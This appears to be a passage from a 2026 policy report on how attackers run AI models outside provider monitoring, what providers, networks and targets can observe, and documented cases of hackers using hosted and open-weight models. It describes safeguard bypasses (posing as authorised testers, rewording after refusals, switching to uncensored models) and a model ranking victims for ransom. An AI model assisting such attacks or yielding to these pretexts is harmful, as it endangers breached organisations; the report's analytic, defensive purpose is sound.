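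Every item in the KYC file is still correct. The checks identify the institute as responsible for the account, which it is, but they do not establish who is using it. The file might help if it included login addresses and the intruder connected from an unusual place, but UNC6508 routed its traffic through infrastructure in the United States to make it look normal.

The proposal would have exempted an American institute from most of these checks, and the November 2026 rule on remote access would not cover one that runs a single extra machine.

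If the intruder attacks another organisation directly from that machine, the file leads investigators to the institute. They would probably soon realise that the institute was a victim too, but they would then have to start again from its login records, which may be incomplete or lead to another hijacked machine.

Stricter checks on renting could make this problem worse, because verified cloud accounts would become more valuable to thieves, just as vetted accounts for hosted models are. The checks are still worth having, because breaking into a company takes more skill than renting a server under an invented name, and some attackers would not manage it. The KYC file also gives the cloud company someone to call when something looks wrong, and the institute, unlike a criminal customer, will want to stop the misuse.

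### Weak machines, large bills and sudden eviction

Most exposed servers cannot run a model like GLM-5.3. In the SentinelLABS survey, the most common models had 8 to 14 billion weights, and the next most common were smaller. About 72% of the model files seen in the survey used 4-bit compression. At that compression, a model with 14 billion weights needs 7 GB of memory, compared with 377 GB for GLM-5.3. The leading models on these servers also belonged to older families than the ones AISI tested, though owners may have installed better models since.

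An attacker running small models on a thousand weak servers can write a thousand times as many fraudulent emails as with one, but cannot combine the models to find a flaw that is too difficult for any of them. SentinelLABS therefore expects exposed servers to be most useful for spam, phishing and disinformation.

Software around the model may make up for some of its weakness. The tool Sysdig captured gave the model one narrow task at a time, and in one version a separate program checked whether its suggestions had worked. Three of the four open-weight models the tool requested had between 4 and 8 billion weights, so its developer evidently thought small models were worth trying. Clark does not report how often these models succeeded.

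A hijacked cloud account gives an attacker access to much better hardware, at least until someone notices the bill. At Lambert's estimated rental price, one eight-chip server would add about $24,000 a month to the owner's bill. A small company would probably notice this within days, but a large university might not, especially if the charge appeared among those of a laboratory that trains its own models. Cloud companies also limit how many AI chips each customer can use, which is why the intruder in the April case had to ask for more. Such a request gives the cloud company a chance to check with a known contact at the customer.

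The attacker can lose the machine at any moment if the owner finds the break-in, changes a password or restarts the server for maintenance. An agent halfway through a long task then loses anything it has not saved elsewhere. UNC6508's long stays inside some networks show that this risk is smaller for a skilled group.

When the owner discovers the intruder, investigators may learn more than they would from a rented server. The victim owns the machine and can hand over the entire disk without waiting for a court order, which a bulletproof host would not do. If the attacker has not wiped the disk, it may contain the model, the software around it and some of the prompts.

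### What owners can do

Owners can secure an exposed server more easily than they can prevent most other break-ins. Clark recommends treating it like an exposed database, by keeping it off the public internet and requiring a login for remote connections. Ollama has no login of its own, so the owner has to put another program in front of it to check who is connecting. Thieves find exposed servers by scanning internet addresses, and organisations can scan their own addresses to find servers they have forgotten.

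Stolen credentials are harder to deal with. According to IT Brief, Google Cloud wants its customers to require a second proof of identity at login. This does not protect the access keys that programs use, since a program can't confirm a login on a phone. So Google Cloud also advises customers to keep keys out of their source code, change them regularly and, where possible, stop using permanent keys. It also asks them to name contacts for security, billing and operations, so that a warning about a sudden charge reaches someone who can act on it.

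Ticong advises research organisations to match any unusual computing to an approved project and a person responsible for it. An unexplained machine with AI chips should lead to a security investigation, even if the finance department notices it first. A low limit on such chips would also restrict what a thief could start without approval.

Changing a stolen password does not shut down a server that the thief has already started, but an owner who deletes the server first may find a new one the next day because the thief can still log in. Ticong recommends ending all active sessions and replacing exposed credentials before removing anything, and then looking for other changes the intruder made, such as new administrators, scheduled tasks or email-forwarding rules.

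These measures suit organisations with someone in charge of security. Many exposed servers are on home connections, where the owner may have installed Ollama and forgotten about it. The internet provider is often the only company that could warn them, and it may not know the server exists.

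## What can still be observed, and by whom

Someone who attacks others with a privately run open-weight model has to get the weights, find chips to run them on, use a network and eventually connect to somebody else's computer. Different companies and people can observe each step, depending on which one it is. Most can tell that computing or communication took place, but very few can tell what it was for.

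### Downloads and chip sales

A site that distributes weights can record which files a visitor downloaded, when, and from which internet address, along with an email address if it requires an account. GLM-5.3's weights take up 753 GB at 8 bits each, so a person who downloads all of them probably has a powerful machine or plans to rent one. But the records don't show whether that person ever runs the model. Researchers and companies download the same files, and an attacker may have got a copy from someone else. Download records might help investigators check a suspect they already have, but they are a poor way to find one.

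A chip seller knows who bought its chips, how many, and where it delivered them. An order for eight chips could come from a university laboratory or a criminal group. The seller doesn't see what the buyer runs, and after a resale it may not know who has the chips. Egan and Heim point out that nobody can take back a chip or control its use once it has been exported, whereas a cloud company can end a customer's access at any time.

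### What the compute provider has on file

A compute provider can see much more than a chip seller because the machine stays in the provider's building. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used privacy policies and interviews with providers to determine what providers collect. The table applies the paper's five categories to a customer who rents an eight-chip server for a week and runs GLM-5.3 on it.

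| Kind of data | Does the provider collect it? | What it would show here |
|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Yes | The name given, the payment details and the login addresses |
| Billing records | Yes | One eight-chip server for 168 hours |
| Power and network use | Yes | When the server was busy and how much data it sent and received |
| Activity of individual chips | Some providers do | How hard the processors and memory were working |
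| Code and data | Not normally | The model, the prompts and the answers |

Billing records are the most reliable of these, because a customer can't alter them. But the bill is the same however much the customer uses the GPUs, so it gives only an upper limit on the work done. Eight H200s running at full speed for a week could perform about 10²² operations, enough for GLM-5.3 to process roughly 120 billion tokens. The real number could be as low as zero, and would probably be far below the limit, since memory speed usually holds inference back.

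A provider can learn a little more from the volume of network traffic. It might notice 753 GB of weights arriving on a new server, although a large collection of videos or scientific data would look much the same. Text takes up far less space. At about four bytes per token, the 100 million tokens in one of AISI's longest hacking runs take up about 400 MB, less than a thousandth of the size of the weights. If the server also carries out the attack, the provider may see it contacting large numbers of other people's machines. That is good evidence of scanning, but it doesn't show that a language model is involved, because people were scanning the internet long before language models could help them.

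Power draw and chip activity show when the machine is working and how hard. An agent that attacks networks would keep the chips busy day and night, but so would a customer-service chatbot for a shop with customers in several time zones.

In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already use such measurements to understand what customers are running, mainly to improve their services. Providers can also close an account. But they can't ban one particular model without looking at a customer's code or data, because they don't know who is running it.

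### Telling training from inference

Researchers have put a lot of work into the narrower question of whether these signals can show that a chip is training a model. Many proposals for regulating AI depend on the answer because they would restrict large training runs but not inference.

Training and inference use power differently. During inference, data passes forward through the model once for each step of the output. In training, the computer also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. It then updates the weights. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. The chip also draws recognisably less power during each update, because the update depends mostly on memory speed.

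Heim and colleagues cited early classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs. They doubted that the classifiers would be as accurate in a commercial data centre, where software and hardware vary much more, and thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) still listed reliable classification of training, inference and non-AI work as an open question.

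The tests of 2026 are considerably better, partly because researchers also tried to fool their own classifiers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine measurements Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, it separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When the researchers disguised training in ways new to the classifier, accuracy averaged 95.2%. It fell to between 43% and 87% when the disguise came from someone who had studied how the classifier worked.

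The classifier's errors matter more when training is rare. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. If a provider checked 10,000 machines once and 100 of them were secretly training models, it would catch about 99 of those and also flag about 300 machines doing other work. Three out of four flags would be wrong, so the provider would need a second, more careful check before accusing any customer.

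Whoever controls the machine could also falsify readings from the chip itself. This matters less when a cloud company monitors a tenant than when a government monitors a data centre's owner. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a sensor around the power cables of one H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in the classifier's training data. The models had between 4 and 21 billion weights, far fewer than GLM-5.3, and each ran on a single chip. Installing the sensor also requires access to the building, which a bulletproof host is unlikely to grant.

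Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a system that checks whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. An inspector records the chip's current during the declared work, and the system raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. It needs no examples of forbidden work. In a test on one H200 with a small model, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip produced one per 8.8 hours, a provider with 10,000 chips would get around 27,000 a day.

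A cheaper approach is to measure the power draw of a whole data centre. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in step, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because requests arrive irregularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter at the building's power supply and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The training run accounted for 90% of the simulated data centre's peak computing power, whereas a single eight-chip server would barely change the power draw of a large facility.

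Power draw is a poor measure even of how much computing took place. The energy an operation uses depends partly on the data and the number format, so very different amounts of work can produce the same reading. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work a meter could miss on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, it could miss 116% of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. An inspector with much greater powers, including the right to repeat the declared work under observed conditions, could reduce it to about 6%.

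The main and more basic problem is that all these systems are designed to detect training and treat inference as harmless, while an attacker who has downloaded a finished model is running inference. In Kimpson's test the declared work was inference, so an attacker who honestly declared that they were running a language model would have passed. A classifier might flag a customer who retrains a model to remove its refusals, but it would also flag every company that adapts a model to its own documents.

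An observer may be able to learn which kind of model is running. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE that distinguished families of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy. The detailed measurements it relied on make a program take 13 to 54 times as long, so no provider could use them on paying customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that most hardware monitoring proposals were designed for training, and argues that the distinction between training and inference may become unreliable as models do more of their work at inference time.

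### Why these signals do not reveal a prompt's purpose

A chip processes a prompt as a series of numbers to multiply. A request to translate a contract and a request to write ransomware can have the same length, go through the same weights and produce answers of the same length, in which case the power draw and the bill would be practically identical. Longer or harder tasks keep the chips busy for longer, but many legitimate tasks are also long or hard.

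Some signals inside the machine contain all or nearly all of the text. One is the record of which experts, or groups of weights, a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recorded these choices for OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model. A second model, trained to reconstruct the text from them, recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. This is a serious privacy problem for anyone who shares such records. Nuriyev and Kulp started with a complete record of the model's choices, so their result does not show that prompts can be recovered from power readings. Other researchers have inferred some of these choices from a chip's performance counters, so less direct measurements may come to reveal more of the text. A cloud company that collected this information to reconstruct text would face the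 same objections as if it read its customers' prompts directly.

Even someone who reads all of the prompts and replies often can't be sure of their purpose, because a company testing its own login page and a thief attacking that page may type the same words.

### Why cloud companies do not read customers' memory

The owner of a computer can usually find a way to read its memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that on an ordinary rented server, the prompts, answers and weights are in memory in readable form while the model is running. Cloud companies could therefore often read this data, though they mostly promise not to.

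Amazon Web Services (AWS) promises in its contract not to access, use or share customers' data without their agreement, except as required to prevent fraud and abuse or to comply with the law. AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* distinguish this data from account information, such as names and billing details, which the company handles under a separate privacy notice. The exception for abuse probably allows AWS to investigate a particular server after a complaint, but it would be strange to read it as allowing AWS to search every customer's memory.

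Privacy law also restricts what cloud companies can do with customers' data. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a customer must generally follow that customer's instructions. The regulation covers information about people, and Heim and colleagues note that data about companies gets much less protection. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act limits when cloud companies can disclose the content they hold for customers.

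A case involving Microsoft shows what a provider can learn without reading a customer's content. In August 2025, *The Guardian* published allegations about an Israeli military unit's use of Microsoft's cloud. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff the following month from the company's president, Brad Smith (2025), said that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's services. According to JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*, Smith said that Microsoft had never accessed the customer's content. It had instead reviewed its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence about how much storage Israel's defence ministry used in the Netherlands and about the ministry's use of AI services. GeekWire reports that Microsoft had earlier acknowledged limits on what it could verify. Microsoft's records were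 good enough to support part of the allegations, but only after journalists had made them.

Encryption is a technical barrier as well as a legal one. Cloud companies routinely encrypt data in storage and in transit over a network, and customers can hold the keys. But a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing closes this gap by having the processor create a protected area whose contents stay encrypted outside the chip, with keys that the cloud company never has. In a process called attestation, the hardware also produces a signed statement of what software it loaded, so that a customer can check the machine before sending it anything.

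For a long time such protection was too slow or too limited for large models. On Nvidia's recent B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of only about 1% to 3% of inference speed when they set up the system well, and 30% to 40% when they did not. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in the technology, but Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz of ETH Zurich found a fairly similar loss of 4% to 8% on the older H100 in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Both teams measured speed and cost, so their results don't prove that the protection would withstand a determined attack. Customers can already rent confidential machines with H100s from Google Cloud, as *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes.

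Under confidential computing, a provider can still see its customer records, its bills and the volume of traffic. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing did not change energy use, so the power measurements described above should still work. It does disable some detailed tools for analysing chip activity, because those tools could leak the protected data.

Cloud companies have good reason to keep customers' memory private. A rented server may hold patient records, a bank's passwords or a newspaper's leaked documents, and a system that could search it for an attacker's prompts could search it for those too. Thieves and governments would want access to that system. Some customers also compete with their cloud company, and would have to trust it not to look at their unreleased products. A search would flag many network defenders, because their prompts resemble those of attackers.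 Attackers could move to a host that doesn't search memory, which would be harder for honest firms.

Searching a rented server's memory for prompts differs from the screening that model providers already do, which most people accept. A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model is asking that company to process it, whereas people often rent servers precisely to keep their data to themselves. If server providers don't search memory, some attacks will go ahead that a search would have caught. Providers can still reduce that harm without reading prompts, by answering complaints quickly and shutting down servers that attack others.

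### The network operator

An internet provider can see which addresses communicate, when, and how much data they exchange. Encryption normally hides the content, but a hosted chatbot sends its answer in small pieces as the model produces it, and the size and timing of those pieces can give clues to what the answer contains.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise a topic chosen in advance from encrypted traffic. They asked 28 hosted models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the traffic. They estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering, an eavesdropper could pick out between 5% and 20% of those conversations for 17 of the models, without any false alarms. Several companies have since added countermeasures,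 though none that the researchers tested gave complete protection. *NetEcho* (2025) reconstructed both prompts and answers from encrypted traffic, with a reported average success rate of 95%.

A dissident using a chatbot has more reason to worry about these results than an attacker with a private server. The researchers knew which service they were monitoring and could send it thousands of questions to learn its patterns. A network operator would not usually know that a rented server was running a model, let alone which one. When an agent runs on the same machine as its model, as it often does, the prompts don't cross the network, and the operator would see only the agent's connections to other computers.

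### Owners and internet-wide scanners

Unlike a cloud company, the owner of a hijacked machine has the right to search all of it for the model, the prompts and the intruder's tools. But the owner has to notice the intruder first, and even a thorough search may not reveal who they were.

Internet-wide scanners, which try to connect to machines across the internet, can find an exposed model server, list the models it offers and sometimes read its system prompt, as SentinelLABS and Censys did in their survey of Ollama servers. TechInformed reports that about 30% of those servers were in China and just over 20% in the United States, so no single government could get most of them secured. Scanning doesn't reveal the prompts that other people send to a server, or who those people are. It also reveals nothing about a private server that refuses connections from strangers, which is how most competent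 users, honest or not, would set one up.

### What the target sees

The target of an attack has the clearest view of its purpose. A compute provider may see only that eight chips are busy, while the target sees someone trying stolen passwords, copying a customer database or encrypting files. The target can recognise these acts as hostile without reading the model's prompts.

The target's logs may also show signs of automation. A program can try a new step within a second or two of the last one failing, work through the night without a break and act on twenty machines at once. Ordinary scripts can do this too, so these signs alone are weak evidence of AI. Stronger evidence is an attacker who repeatedly responds sensibly to unfamiliar error messages within seconds, because a script can handle only problems its author foresaw. Even then, a skilled person with good tools might produce a similar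 log, and if a person only asked a model for advice, the log would look like ordinary human activity.

Identifying the model is much harder. Different models given the same task may run the same standard commands, and the same model may choose different commands on different days. Attackers can also change an open-weight model or the software around it, and De Gregorio points out that they can disable watermarks. In the May 2026 attack on a company's database, Sysdig could see the agent's actions but not its prompts. A target may occasionally find instructions or code containing a model's name. This shows at most which model the attacker intended to use, and someone could have planted the name to mislead.

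The target of an attack usually cares less about which model was used than about how the intruder got in and what they took. The model's identity matters more to governments trying to decide whether open-weight models are making attacks worse.

### What a seized server can contain

Investigators who obtain the server can sometimes learn more from it than from any model provider. A provider's logs contain the exchanges that passed through its model, usually for about the last 30 days. An attacker may have used several accounts or several companies, so each provider may have only part of the record. A private server may hold the agent's whole working record, including its instructions, every prompt and answer, the output of each command, notes on different victims, stolen files and earlier versions of the tools. The record may go back to the first tests. It can also show whether the attacker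 altered the model and where a person stepped in to correct the agent.

Such a record can help identify victims who don't yet know that anyone broke in. It can also show how much the model decided and how much a person decided, which the target's logs leave unclear.

But this evidence exists only if the software saved it. Many programs for running models keep a conversation in memory and discard it afterwards, and turning off the machine usually erases whatever is still in memory. The attacker may have deleted what was saved to disk, or the host may have given the disk to another customer. It can also take investigators months to find the right server, which may not be the one that contacted the victim, and to get access through a court or a willing owner.

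A model provider may be able to block a request before the user gets an answer. Investigators might learn far more about an attack from a seized server, but only after it has harmed the victim.

### Five settings compared

The table compares what others can learn and do while an attacker uses a model in five settings. It leaves out the target, who may see the same hostile actions in all five.

| Setting | Content: who could read the prompts | Identity: whose name is on record | Timing: when someone could notice | Power to stop |
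|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The model provider, unless it has agreed not to | The account holder's, which may be false or stolen | During the request, or within days | The model provider can close the account |
| Verified cloud | Normally only the customer | The customer's, after a check | Usually after a complaint, sooner if traffic looks hostile | The compute provider can shut down the server |
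| Non-KYC provider | The customer, and the seller if it runs the model | Often nobody's, though payments and logins may leave a trail | Usually after a complaint | The provider can, if it is willing |
| Hijacked machine | The owner, by searching the machine | The victim's | When the owner spots the bill or the break-in, from hours to more than a year later | The owner or the cloud company can |
| Own hardware | Only the user, unless police seize the machine | Perhaps the buyer's, in the chip seller's records | Usually after an attack, if at all | Police can, once they find the machine |

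## What attackers have been found using

By late 2026 an attacker with enough money or stolen hardware could run a strong model that no AI company monitored. Many of the attackers whose methods have become public still used Claude, ChatGPT or another hosted model. Researchers have also found attackers using mostly Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, but those attackers didn't necessarily run the models themselves. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its weights and also sells access to the same models on its own servers, so an attacker using DeepSeek may be using a hosted model.

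### Attackers who kept using hosted models

Anthropic's year-long study of 832 banned accounts gives some idea of what attackers are willing to ask a hosted model. Guru and colleagues picked these accounts from a larger set of bans because the accounts had enough detail to classify what each user had done. They scored each user's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude had contributed, and how much harm the activity had caused or could have caused. They added the points instead of multiplying them so that someone who had built working malware would not score zero just because Anthropic knew of no victim.

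The share of users with a medium or higher score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Activity aimed at developing attack tools fell by 12%, while attempts to list the accounts on a network rose by 8.9%. Someone who needs such a list has usually broken in already. Better detection may explain part of the shift, according to the paper. Even so, many attackers exposed the most incriminating part of their work to a company that logs its users' prompts.

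Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco, studied prompt logs that hackers had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Programs such as Claude Code and Codex, which let a model write code and run commands on the user's computer, save these logs on that computer. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, writes that most of the hackers got past the models' safeguards just by saying they had permission. Novices could build working malicious programs but struggled to improve them, while experts got sophisticated results.

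After a model refused a request, one hacker in the Talos logs switched to an "uncensored" version, which complied. Uncensored models are usually open-weight models retrained to stop refusing. The hacker may have run this one privately, but some companies also sell access to such models.

Axios reports that the hackers mostly used closed models. This is unsurprising, because Talos was looking for the logs that cloud-based models leave behind. It would have been much less likely to find a hacker who ran a private model with different software.

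OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* covers more than 1,000 sessions by a single attacker. A friend of the researchers discovered that someone had broken into their server and was using it to attack other companies. Before cleaning the machine, the friend copied the attacker's working directory, which held full records of the attacker's Claude and Codex sessions and evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

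Across all those sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one. The attacker described everything as an authorised security test. When a model objected, he softened the request and repeated the claim. Claude ranked the victims by how much ransom their stolen data might bring, in a report titled "Goldmine". The session records contain only the warnings that reached the attacker, so Anthropic or OpenAI may have noticed more afterwards, though too late to protect the 14 companies.

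The attacker was not especially capable. Uren notes in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the attacker edited his CV on the hacked server, which gave the researchers his full name. He was also using a software developer's Claude installation. He broke into the developer's rented server on 2 February 2026 and two weeks later copied the whole installation to a server he controlled. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that his files included other stolen Claude installations, so he probably did this routinely. Anthropic could read the prompts, but the account was presumably in the developer's name.

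State-linked hackers have also used hosted models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes how the espionage group with the highest possible score in Anthropic's study built its attack system around Claude Code. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports two more cases. A group called Slime22 posed as an engineer running a security test, then used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company. A small Chinese company that sells hacking software asked ChatGPT to help decrypt a database of Signal messages from a Western think tank.

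### Chinese models, and who was running them

The broadest evidence that state hackers have adopted open-weight models comes from the Taiwanese security company TeamT5. In August 2026 it said that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop malware. NDTV reports that TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs of groups using DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group used it to write exploits, and another to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains.

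The doubling is hard to interpret because NDTV gives no starting number or dates, and the groups may have had other reasons to attack more often. TeamT5 also could not always tell which model a group had used.

It is also unclear who ran the models. TeamT5's researchers attributed DeepSeek's popularity to its performance, weak safeguards, low cost and ease of customisation. Customisation suggests that some groups had their own copies, but the low price could equally have attracted them to DeepSeek's hosted service. The researchers had seen no attack that used Kimi K3, and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. If they are right, hardware costs are limiting even some state-linked groups.

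Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was able to establish where one hacker's model was running. The hacker, based in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, sent orders through the messaging app Telegram to an open-source agent program that used DeepSeek to make its decisions. In response to one order, the agent started a file server in the wrong directory and exposed the hacker's access keys, target lists and session records on the open internet. The settings showed that the agent reached DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own API, so the hacker was using a hosted model and DeepSeek was in a position to read every prompt.

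In a session from May 2026, the agent first tried to exploit a flaw in a program for building AI applications. It found 84 copies online, one of them a vulnerable version, but that copy's settings blocked the attack. It then decided by itself to look for a more widespread program and picked one with about 25,000 copies in China. It checked around 40 addresses and found three vulnerable versions, but failed again because the attack needed a form that anyone could use without logging in. The agent was good at searching for targets quickly, but none of the autonomous campaigns fully compromised one, though Unit 42 thinks they came close. In the confirmed break-ins, the same hacker worked by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

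OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) says that Western AI platforms refused to help the hacker. This is accurate for OpenAI, which confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it links to the campaign before Unit 42 contacted the company. It is less certain for Anthropic, because the hacker's Claude Code history contained only connection tests and other minor setup requests, which gave Claude little reason to refuse.

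Some attackers combine products from different companies. Deepwatch describes suspected Chinese state operators who used DeepSeek V4-Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands in attacks on government systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. An investigator who finds Claude Code on an attacker's machine therefore can't assume that the attacker used Claude for reasoning.

The most alarming attack of the summer provides the least evidence about which models attackers use. On 12 August 2026, the Israeli company Dream published research on an intrusion into an Asian government in which up to eight AI agents worked at the same time (OODA Loop, *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack*). Over four days, the attackers compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They also moved into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety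 agency and at least seven energy companies (Lagonsin, 2026, *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*).

Dream did not name the targeted country, but a person familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* it was Taiwan, according to Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the incident and said its monitoring units had noticed unusual activity in July, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026).

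Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, writes in *Dark models* (2026) that Dream could not determine which model the agents used. The attackers built their tool from two open-source agent frameworks, but these are only the software around a model and also work with hosted models. The attackers told the model that it was taking part in an authorised test. They wouldn't have needed to do that with a model retrained to obey, so the model probably still had its safeguards. It could have been a hosted model or an unmodified open-weight one.

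A report on how attackers use AI, published by Google on 16 November 2026, gives firmer evidence of privately run models. It describes exploit_agent, a system Google found on an exposed server. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it without human involvement. The operator had connected it to several frontier models and several local ones. "Local" normally means that the operator runs the model, so some prompts probably went to AI companies and others probably stayed on the operator's machines.

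A week later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining freely available attack software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The statement does not give the share of attacks that used each, and prompts sent through a reseller may still reach an AI company.

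Criminals' claims to have a private model also deserve some suspicion. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal AI service that presented itself as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards it had bypassed. Its customers may have thought that nobody could monitor them, while their prompts went to an ordinary AI company.

| Case | Model | Who ran the model | Who else could read the prompts |
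|---|---|---|---|
| 832 banned accounts | Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Hacker who breached 14 companies | Claude and Codex | Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| State-linked groups that TeamT5 followed | Often DeepSeek, sometimes unidentified | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hacker in Zhuhai | Mainly DeepSeek | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| Attack on Taiwan's government | Unidentified | Unknown | Unknown |
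| exploit_agent | Several frontier and local models | AI companies and probably the operator | AI companies, for some of the prompts |
| Intruders in victims' clouds, possibly UNC6508 | Open-weight models | The intruders | The victims, by searching their machines |

Only the last two cases give good reason to think that attackers ran a model out of every AI company's sight.

### What a count of banned accounts leaves out

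A model provider can count only the attackers who use its service and whom it catches. The number of bans therefore depends on three things:

bans = attackers using AI × share who use the hosted model × share of those the provider catches

The provider knows the number of bans and can at best estimate the rest. In the invented figures below, a provider bans 180 attackers in one year and 90 in the next, with three possible explanations for the fall.

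| Invented example | Attackers using AI | Share on the hosted model | Share caught | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 90% | 20% | 180 |
| Second year: less misuse | 500 | 90% | 20% | 90 |
| Second year: attackers move to private models | 1,500 | 30% | 20% | 90 |
| Second year: attackers hide better | 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 90 |

The provider would publish the same figure of 90 whether misuse had halved or the number of attackers had grown by half while most of them moved to their own servers. A government that took the figure as good news would be badly wrong in the second case. A rise in bans is just as ambiguous, since the provider may have become better at catching people.

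Departures can also change the mix of skill among the remaining attackers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 of the 900 attackers on a hosted model are experts. If 200 of the experts move to private servers, the expert share falls from 33% to 14%. The provider may then report that its attackers are becoming less skilled, even though no individual's skill has changed.

Guru and colleagues found the opposite trend, with riskier users making up a growing share. That is mild evidence that the most dangerous users were not leaving Claude in large numbers. But the study ended in March 2026, three months before GLM-5.2 came out, so it can't show what happened once attackers had a stronger model to move to.

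Evidence from attackers' own machines could help fill the gap, because investigators can find a private model there as easily as a hosted one. Suppose police seize machines from 100 attackers who used AI. Forty of them used the hosted model, and the provider had already banned eight of those 40. This suggests that the provider catches about 20% of the attackers on its service. If it banned 180 attackers that year, about 900 were probably using the service. Since those 900 would be about 40% of all attackers using AI, the total would be about 2,250.

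The hacker in Zhuhai is a real example of this overlap, since OpenAI had disabled a linked account before Unit 42 shared its findings. But a calculation like this needs many cases, and the machines that investigators find are not a fair sample. OALABS, Unit 42, Talos and Google all relied on attackers who had left their files where others could get them. Careless attackers are probably also easier for a model provider to catch. If so, the 20% estimate is too high and there are more attackers than calculated.

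### Did logging hold attackers back until GLM-5.2?

Joshua Saxe thinks the risk of exposure limited how much attackers used AI agents before GLM-5.2 was released. To use a frontier model, an attacker had to keep setting up fake accounts and talk the model into helping. Even someone who managed both left a record of their methods, goals and targets that the provider could later pass to defenders. In Saxe's view, GLM-5.2 removed this risk in June 2026 by offering similar abilities on a private server. He expected criminals to use such servers for everything from break-ins to long-running romance and investment scams.

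The evidence from before June doesn't fit this very well. Attackers used Claude for live operations against real networks, one of them for more than 1,000 sessions, and often did little to disguise their purpose. Saxe could fairly reply that the logs contain only people who didn't care about being logged or didn't think about it. That may be true, but it makes it very hard to find out how many attackers logging deterred.

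According to Unit 42, the hacker in Zhuhai sent traffic for Claude Code and Codex through an intermediary to make it harder to trace, and turned off Codex's storage of responses. But the same person connected directly to DeepSeek, which could log the prompts just as easily. The hacker seems to have worried about being logged by a Western company, and perhaps even more about being refused by one. Unit 42 thinks the hacker probably chose DeepSeek because it was the most permissive model. TeamT5's chief analyst gives a similar explanation for Chinese hackers in general, saying that Western models are in demand but their restrictions take much more effort to get around.

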